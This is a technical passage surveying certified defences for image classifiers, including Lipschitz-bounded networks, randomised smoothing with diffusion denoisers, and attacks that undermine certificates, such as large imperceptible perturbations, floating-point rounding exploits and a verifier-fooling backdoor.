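### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Another kind of certified defence builds the network so that its output can never change much faster than its input, and therefore needs no verifier. A function is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant.

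Suppose that no logit can change by more than L times the largest change to any pixel value. An attacker can then lower the correct logit by at most L·ε and raise a wrong one by at most L·ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2L·ε. For ℓ2 changes, the vector of logits moves by at most L·ε in Euclidean length. The most damaging move splits this equally between the two logits, which shrinks the margin by √2·L·ε. The certified radius, within which the answer cannot change, is therefore

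margin / (2L) for ℓ∞ and margin / (√2·L) for ℓ2

where the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. A network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.25 in the ℓ∞ case and about 0.35 in the ℓ2 case. One ordinary pass through the network gives the margin, so the certificate costs almost nothing.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is also bounded. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

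An ordinary trained network also has a Lipschitz constant, unless it uses the attention layers found in transformers. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) notes that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but usually a loose one. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, and a larger bound means a smaller certified radius.

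Designers give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product of these constants is also at most 1. For ℓ2 changes, the constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so its constant is exactly 1. Early methods added a penalty to the loss that made the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always yields an allowed matrix.

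Khan and colleagues tried an approach that requires less computation, penalising sensitivity only at random points near the training images. On MNIST, their best network kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while networks without the penalty almost completely failed. But an attacker may find a more sensitive point that training never sampled, so the researchers call the robustness empirical and claim no certificate.

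The activation function also matters. ReLU discards negative values, which tends to shrink differences between inputs, and layers that cannot enlarge these differences cannot restore them. Many designs instead use GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and loses only their original order. ReLU can still work if each layer adds its result to its input, as in residual networks.

A limit on a network's sensitivity makes certificates possible, but they are useful only if training also produces large enough margins between logits. A network with L = 1 that gives every class nearly the same logit has certified radii close to zero. The loss therefore penalises margins below √2·ε for an ℓ2 budget of ε. Some versions stop rewarding margins well above this threshold, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

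### Why SortNet leads at 8/255

SortNet, from Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2022), applies the Lipschitz approach to ℓ∞ changes. At 8/255, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.39%, about five points higher than that of the best ReLU networks, and its clean accuracy is about the same as theirs.

Under ℓ∞, a layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 only if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1. This severely restricts ordinary networks. For example, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two values as a + ReLU(b − a), but the absolute weights inside the ReLU add up to 2. Each SortNet neuron instead adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum. It can select the largest of these values by giving it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. The absolute weights then add up to 1, so the neuron doesn't amplify an attack.

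Melis and colleagues attribute the result to this specialised design. A likely reason is that SortNet's sensitivity limit stays at 1 at any depth, whereas IBP bounds widen from layer to layer unless training shrinks or rearranges the weights. Keeping those bounds tight restricts a ReLU network more as the budget grows. This would also explain why SortNet trails at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, where ReLU networks can train mostly on attacks and rely on branch and bound for the difficult part of verification, while SortNet's restriction applies at every budget.

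### Results for ℓ2 changes

Lipschitz networks work best against ℓ2 changes, and researchers usually test them at budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. These budgets are small. The smallest is an ℓ2 length of 0.14, less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget for attacks on CIFAR-10. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each colour value by only 0.65/255.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled these networks to two billion weights. Earlier designs recomputed their orthogonal matrices from other parameters at every training step, which took a lot of computation in large networks. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one at every update by a matrix that is very nearly a small rotation. Once per epoch, the training program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

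LipNeXt also has no convolutions, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the weight is −1. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest.

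These are CIFAR-10 results from the same paper, with earlier networks for comparison:

| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million weights | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
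| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated images help certified networks as they help adversarially trained ones. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Generated images also account for more of the improvement in the table than LipNeXt's design does. BRONet gained 7.7 points at 36/255 from generated images, while the smaller LipNeXt beat a BRONet of similar size by 0.6 points without them. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, so the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly.

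On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet had reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million weights and generated images, but its clean accuracy was only 52.3%. LipNeXt improved more on earlier networks at a radius of 1, the usual test for randomised smoothing, a method whose guarantees are probabilistic. At that radius, its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, and its clean accuracy is 41.0%, compared with 18.8%. Doubling LipNeXt from one billion to two billion weights added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

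## Randomised smoothing with votes over noisy copies

Interval bounds and Lipschitz limits depend on what happens inside each layer, so they restrict the design or training of the network. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can alter the result.

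Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues turned this idea into a certified defence, but their guarantee understated the protection the defence gives. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest guarantee that can be derived from the vote alone. They also certified classifiers on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which deterministic methods could not then handle.

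### The certified radius

The network that labels the noisy copies is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, gives the class that f is most likely to return when every pixel value receives its own random Gaussian change with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability of the winning class. If p is above ½, g returns the same answer for every change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

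R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and lowering it to 0.6 gives 0.13.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images gave a network little protection, but smoothing also adds noise when it classifies. An attacker can therefore only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the attacker's change has length 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the clouds before and after the change overlap by 92%, so no class can gain or lose more than eight percentage points of the vote, whatever the base classifier does.

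### Why the radius holds

The overlap argument is simple but gives too small a radius. Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius by looking for the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f labels noisy copies of x as A with probability p. An attacker adds δ to the image. The worst case is the classifier that, among all those with the same p at x, is least likely to label noisy copies of x + δ as A.

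Such a classifier has to label as A a region of images that has probability p under the noise centred at x and as little probability as possible under the noise centred at x + δ. It should start with the images whose probability rises least, or falls most, when the centre moves. This choice is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two distributions apart. For two Gaussians of the same width, the ratio of the probabilities depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ. The region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.

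Moving the centre by δ brings it closer to that boundary, and the probability of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the vote. A change of length 0.64 moves the centre onto the boundary and leaves A with exactly half. Any other base classifier with the same p gives A at least as large a share after the same change, so the radius holds for all of them.

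This is also the largest radius that can be certified if only p is known about f, because the worst-case classifier fails just beyond it. For a real network, the radius is usually conservative. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

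With more than two classes, the formula treats all the losing votes as if they had gone to a single class. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up only 10%, a more general formula, σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)), gives 0.38 instead of 0.13. Most experiments use the simpler version.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

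1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p from this count, with a 0.1% chance that the true p is lower.
4. If the limit is above ½, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because reusing the first ones would inflate the share of a class that won the first count partly by luck. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63.

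Even a unanimous vote certifies only a finite radius. If the true probability were p, the chance of n unanimous votes would be pⁿ, and setting this to 0.001 with n = 100,000 gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. This maximum radius grows very slowly with the number of samples, from 3.2σ with ten thousand copies to about 4.35σ with a million.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, unlike one from interval bounds, with a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces too large a radius. Over 10,000 test images, up to ten false certificates would be normal. A more cautious user can set the error rate to one in a million, which lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and it covers the ideal smoothed classifier, while a working system answers from a limited number of votes.

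Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Classifying an image without computing a radius needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier was 65% accurate, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. These rates are for ordinary images, but an attacker can provoke abstentions.

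### How much noise to add

More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of the vote, but it also hides the picture and makes the vote closer. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with one pretrained classifier, a noise-removing network in front of it and 10,000 copies per image. The columns after clean accuracy give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius:

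| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |

Certified accuracy is zero beyond a radius of 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5, because even a unanimous vote cannot certify a larger radius. Papers usually test three values of σ and report the best result at each radius, so a row of published figures often combines results from two or three different classifiers.

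### Training the base classifier

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images. A network trained only on clean images does this badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore added fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, with the same σ as in the vote.

Hadi Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the vote over noisy copies instead of the network's prediction on a single image. It averages the network's output probabilities over several noisy copies and follows the gradient of the loss on that average. The network then trains on noisy versions of the attacked image.

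Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) report in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that, at a radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10. Other methods do about as well without an attack during training. MACER, which trains the network to increase the certified radius directly, reaches 59.0% on the same CIFAR-10 test. Consistency, which penalises different answers on different noisy copies of the same picture, reaches 58.1%.

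### Removing the noise first

All these methods need a network trained specially for noise. Salman, Sun and colleagues avoided this in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the proof still applies. On ImageNet at a radius of about 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 from 4% to 31% without access to its weights, and to 33% with access. They also used the method to protect commercial image-recognition services that they could only query.

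Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model has learned to clean up pictures of the form

√α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

for many values of α. To use it for smoothing, one picks the α at which the noise has the right strength relative to the image, which means (1 − α)/α = σ². The diffusion model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0 and α is 0.5.

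Carlini and colleagues used only one step, which gives the model's first guess at the whole clean image, instead of the many small steps that generate a picture. This is much faster, and classifiers were also more accurate on the images it produced. They suggest that the first step uses all the information in the noisy picture. Later steps fill in plausible detail, which may belong to the wrong class.

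Combining a 552-million-weight diffusion model with a 305-million-weight classifier, without retraining either, certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, up from a previous best of 57%. The advantage disappeared at larger radii. At 3.0, this method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier ensemble method.

### Training on the denoiser's mistakes

One reason for the weakness at large radii is that the denoiser makes bigger mistakes when there is more noise. After a single denoising step, the result is

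denoised image = clean image + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

An ordinary classifier has not been trained on pictures with this kind of error. Carlini and colleagues had improved their CIFAR-10 results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) adds a search for harmful noise. The method draws random noise, takes a gradient step that changes the noise to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains the classifier on the resulting picture. This is adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise and the denoiser stays fixed.

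On CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-110 classifier, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 to 46.6%, from 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. At a radius of 0.25, both scored 69.6%. This fits the explanation, since the denoiser's errors are larger at the noise levels that large radii require.

### Doing without the denoiser

Running a diffusion model before the classifier adds a lot of computation to every vote. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs. In the first stage, which uses no labels, the program adds the same random noise to a picture at two slightly different strengths. The network learns to give the two versions similar internal representations, and to give different ones to other pictures in the batch. Repeating this at many strengths links almost clean pictures to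 very noisy ones through a chain of small steps. A second loss does the same for cropped and recoloured versions of clean pictures, because without it the network tends to settle on trivial representations.

The second stage trains the network on labelled noisy pictures and rewards confident answers that agree across noisy copies. Lei and colleagues found it difficult to train a transformer this way from scratch, but training went smoothly after the first stage.

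Their medium-sized network took six seconds to certify an ImageNet picture using 10,000 noisy copies, while the diffusion approach of Carlini and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds with a classifier of the same size. The new network was also more accurate, with 62.6% against 61.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 27.0% against 21.2% at a radius of 2.0. A deeper version was more accurate still at every radius.

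### ImageNet results

DensePure, which Chaowei Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2022, spends even more computing on the denoiser. It cleans each noisy copy several times with different random draws and takes a vote among the resulting labels. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, quote its results at two radii, and they are the highest in this table of certified accuracies:

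| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure | – | 67.0% | – | 42.2% | – |
| Representation training, deeper network (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
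| Training on the worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The comparison is rough because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, which gives their 74% a margin of error of about nine points either way. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images.

The choice of classifier also strongly affects certified accuracy. When Lei and colleagues reran the diffusion approach with a smaller classifier, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 41.4% instead of 54.3%. Their rerun of DensePure got 38.4% instead of 67.0%, and took 52 minutes per image. Much of the progress since 2019 therefore comes from better pretrained classifiers. Smoothing can use these unchanged, which is an advantage over methods that have to train their own networks under tight restrictions.

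Smoothing leads deterministic methods by a wide margin on ImageNet, where the largest LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, while Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. However, LipNeXt's guarantees are certain and need only one pass through the network, and its classifier was not pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs.

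### Noise chosen for each image

Some pictures remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so a single σ is a compromise. Choosing σ separately for each picture is difficult because the proof compares votes on the original and altered pictures taken with the same σ, and an attacker's change might also alter the choice of σ.

Sun and colleagues proved that if the choice of σ cannot change within a radius R₁ of the image, and the vote with that σ has a certified radius R₂, then the answer is certified up to the smaller of the two. They used smoothing again to get R₁. A second network processes noisy copies of the image, and a vote over its outputs sets σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Each of the two votes is allowed half of the permitted 0.1% error.

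The second network learns from the certified radii that each σ gives on the training images. The labels are soft because choosing the wrong σ sometimes barely reduces the certified radius. For example, if the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the label gives the middle σ a probability of 0.71, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the probability is only 0.36.

Earlier methods kept σ constant in more awkward ways. Two stored a region around each test image as it arrived, so an answer could depend on which images came before. Another, Multiscale, tried the largest σ first and kept it if it gave any certificate, so it often used too much noise.

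At a radius of 1.0, the new method certified 24.68% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 21.33% for Multiscale. On ImageNet, it certified 48.0% of images at the same radius, compared with 41.0% for Multiscale. It took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 without any fine-tuning did better than choosing σ for each image at every radius from 0.5 to 1.5, with 52.4% at 1.0. On CIFAR-10, it was ahead up to 1.25. Choosing σ for each image gives one classifier some certified accuracy at both small and large radii, but someone who knows in advance which radius matters would still do better with a single well-chosen σ.

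Noise can also differ from pixel to pixel. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) proved that existing certificates still apply if one divides the attacker's change at each pixel by the relative noise there. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, which extends further in the directions with more noise. They report relative gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius, the usual measure, still depends on the least noisy pixel, so it leaves out part of the extra region.

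### Cheaper certificates

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Several methods use fewer noisy copies without weakening the guarantee. They stop sampling once the radius is precise enough, use fewer copies for easy pictures, or reuse votes from a closely related classifier.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, removed the need for a vote on each new image. They ran the vote once on the training images, then trained a copy of the base classifier, the surrogate, to predict each class's share of the votes from the clean image in a single pass. On a separate set of images, they measured how far the surrogate overestimates the winning share and chose a correction large enough to cover the overestimate for nearly all of them. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the correction is 0.05, the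 corrected share is 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. The uncorrected prediction would give 0.82.

Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved with ordinary sampling, and the method saved up to 10,000 passes per picture. After about 100,000 pictures, the computation saved equals the computation used for the initial sampling and training.

This saving seriously weakens the guarantee against deliberate attacks. The correction is reliable for new pictures from the same source as the calibration images, but an attacker's pictures don't come from that source. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, while the user gets the surrogate's answer. The surrogate is an ordinary network that may have its own adversarial examples, and the proof does not rule out the possibility that it mislabels an altered picture and reports a large radius.

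### Smoothing features instead of answers

Many systems now share one image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and use the features for several tasks. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the features over noisy copies instead of counting votes. They measure how similar two sets of features are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If S is the average of ½(1 + cosine) between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean picture, then after any change of ℓ2 length ε the cosine is at least

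2 · Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

If the average cosine is 0.9, S is 0.95. At σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.25 then leaves a cosine of at least 0.75. Xia and colleagues raise S without changing the encoder, by adding a denoiser before it and a small correcting network after it.

The bound certifies the answer when the final step compares features by cosine similarity, as in classifiers that match an image to written class names. If a language model generates text from the features, the features still stay close to the originals, but the text has no comparable guarantee.

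### Why ℓ∞ changes are harder

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness to changes of limited ℓ2 length, but changes within an ℓ∞ budget can have a very large ℓ2 length. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 but about 12.2 on a 224×224 ImageNet image, and certified radii on ImageNet seldom exceed 3.

An ℓ2 radius of R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet.

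For small ℓ∞ budgets on small images, the ℓ2 certificates from smoothing are good enough. Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This certificate also covers every ℓ∞ change of 2/255, because the ℓ2 length of such a change is at most 0.43. The result is slightly higher than the 64.54% of MTL-IBP, the best of the ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. Clean accuracy is also higher, at 91.2% compared with 79.87% for MTL-IBP. Part of the difference comes from pretraining on extra photographs.

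At 8/255 the order reverses, with SortNet certifying 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and no classifier tested by Sun and colleagues certified more than 8.83% at 1.75. Networks trained for large radii do better, but even at 1.0 the highest CIFAR-10 figure that Hedayatnia and colleagues list is 46.6%, and certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. On ImageNet, the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 6.1. Certifying that with 100,000 copies would take a unanimous vote under noise with σ = 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

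Cohen and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian noise, a better proof cannot remove this limit. If the vote is the only information, the certifiable changes form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. Once the ℓ∞ budget exceeds R/√d, the corners of the ℓ∞ box lie outside this ball, and for each corner some base classifier has the same vote but fails there.

A different kind of noise might seem a better match for the ℓ∞ box, but the obvious candidate is far worse. Hong and colleagues list the radius for noise spread evenly between −λ and λ at every value:

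2λ · ( 1 − (3/2 − p)^(1/d) )

Even if every vote agreed, certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would need λ to be about 70, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Avrim Blum and colleagues (2020), proves that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ budget of ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d at almost every pixel. The standard deviation required for Gaussian noise already grows at that rate, so other distributions can improve on it only by a constant factor.

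Higher resolution hurts less than the √d in the formula suggests, because neighbouring pixels in a large picture share much of their information. Enlarging a picture from 56 to 224 pixels on each side multiplies √d by four, but averaging blocks of four by four pixels also reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the larger picture can tolerate four times as much noise. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues used this argument to defend ℓ2 certificates on large pictures, and it applies as long as the extra pixels add no detail that the classifier needs.

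The impossibility results apply only to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier with a given vote, including the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary that looks nothing like a trained network. A certificate that used more information about the particular network could be larger, but it would lose some of the generality that lets smoothing work with any classifier.

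## How certified classifiers are circumvented

If a certificate is sound, no attack within its perturbation budget can change the certified prediction. An attacker can still circumvent a certified classifier by making larger changes to the image, exploiting rounding errors that the proof doesn't account for, tampering with the training data, or stopping the classifier from answering.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

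A certificate shows only that a classifier's answer is stable, so an altered image can be certified with a wrong answer. Suppose a photograph has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker changes it by a distance of 5, and the classifier gives the altered version a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.6. Both certificates are true. The two certified regions have different labels, so they can't overlap, and the attacker's change must be at least 1.1, the sum of the two radii. The certificates offer no protection against changes larger than that.

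*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which is designed to find large changes to an image that are hard to see. The attack penalises the average change in each colour channel, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and different changes to red, green and blue, instead of keeping the total change within a fixed budget. The resulting changes tend to be soft shading that preserves the colours. To get a large certified radius from a smoothed classifier, the attack lowers the loss for a wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image, until nearly all of them are assigned to that class.

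| Dataset | σ | Average radius, unaltered images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certified radii than the answers for unaltered images at every noise level. On ImageNet with more noise, the wrong answers had smaller radii, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation.

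The attack was also tested on networks trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the larger networks correctly classified and certified 28.8% of unaltered images on average, while the attack produced certified misclassifications for 32.7%. At 2/255, the figures were 46.1% and 50.2%.

Ghiasi and colleagues stress that these certificates remain technically correct. The attack also does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, because the testers know the original images and their labels. It misleads someone who receives an unknown picture and treats a large certified radius as a sign that the label is right. It is less certain how well the changes escape notice, because the experiments used the penalties as a substitute for human judgement and did not measure it directly.

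### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates usually assume exact arithmetic, but networks and most verifiers use floating-point numbers. These hold about 7 significant digits in 32-bit form and 16 in 64-bit form, so the computer rounds the result of every operation. The verifier may also add numbers in a different order from the network, which gives slightly different totals.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these differences into adversarial examples. They used networks trained with PGD and MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimisation program. Their attack has three steps:

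1. Dim a photograph until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the budget where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to that image, staying within the budget, until rounding errors tip the network into a wrong answer.

An attack on five implementations of the same network, using 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 were against the implementation that used the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors.

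The dimmed photographs were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could certify, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found failures around unaltered test images. They moved each image towards the class boundary in tiny steps until the network's answer changed, measured the distance, and used a verifier to check whether the answer was constant within that distance. On an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden units, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%). β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a much smaller network.

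These percentages overstate the problem. The adversarial examples lie at the edge of the certified region, sometimes inside it by a margin that appears only in the thirteenth decimal place. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances in floating point, so some of the violations may be measurement errors. When they allowed for such errors on linear classifiers for MNIST, the highest attack success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not repeat this test on neural networks.

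Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not always enough, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a linear classifier whose radius is too large by more than 0.1. They instead propose rounded interval arithmetic, in which the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success to zero on random linear classifiers, the only models on which they tested it.

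A deep network is harder to protect, because the limits have to cover the rounding errors of both the deployed network and the verifier. Jia and Rinard point out that a proof based on such limits may fail if someone later runs the network with a faster convolution algorithm or on a chip with lower precision. An exact verifier would be slow, and its results would hold only for a network that also runs exactly. Another option is to restrict weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error.

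Looser verifiers happen to be somewhat protected from this attack. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so the attack had no false certificates to exploit. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to fool CROWN.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

Rounding becomes a serious weakness when the attacker supplies the network, as a company might when it submits a product for approval. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network whose behaviour depends on the order of a single addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ is so large that adding 1 to it changes nothing. Therefore

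(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1, but (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0

The deployed network adds the 1 last. MIPVerify's optimisation program added the terms in a different order and got a different result, so the verifier treated the unit as permanently off.

They used this unit as the switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the predicted digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can always trigger the backdoor. The true error under attack is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

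An inspector would notice a weight of 10¹⁷, but the designer can spread it over many layers. With 50 layers, each weight needs to be only about 2.2, because 2.2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁷. The version with spread-out weights still fooled the verifier in nearly every test.

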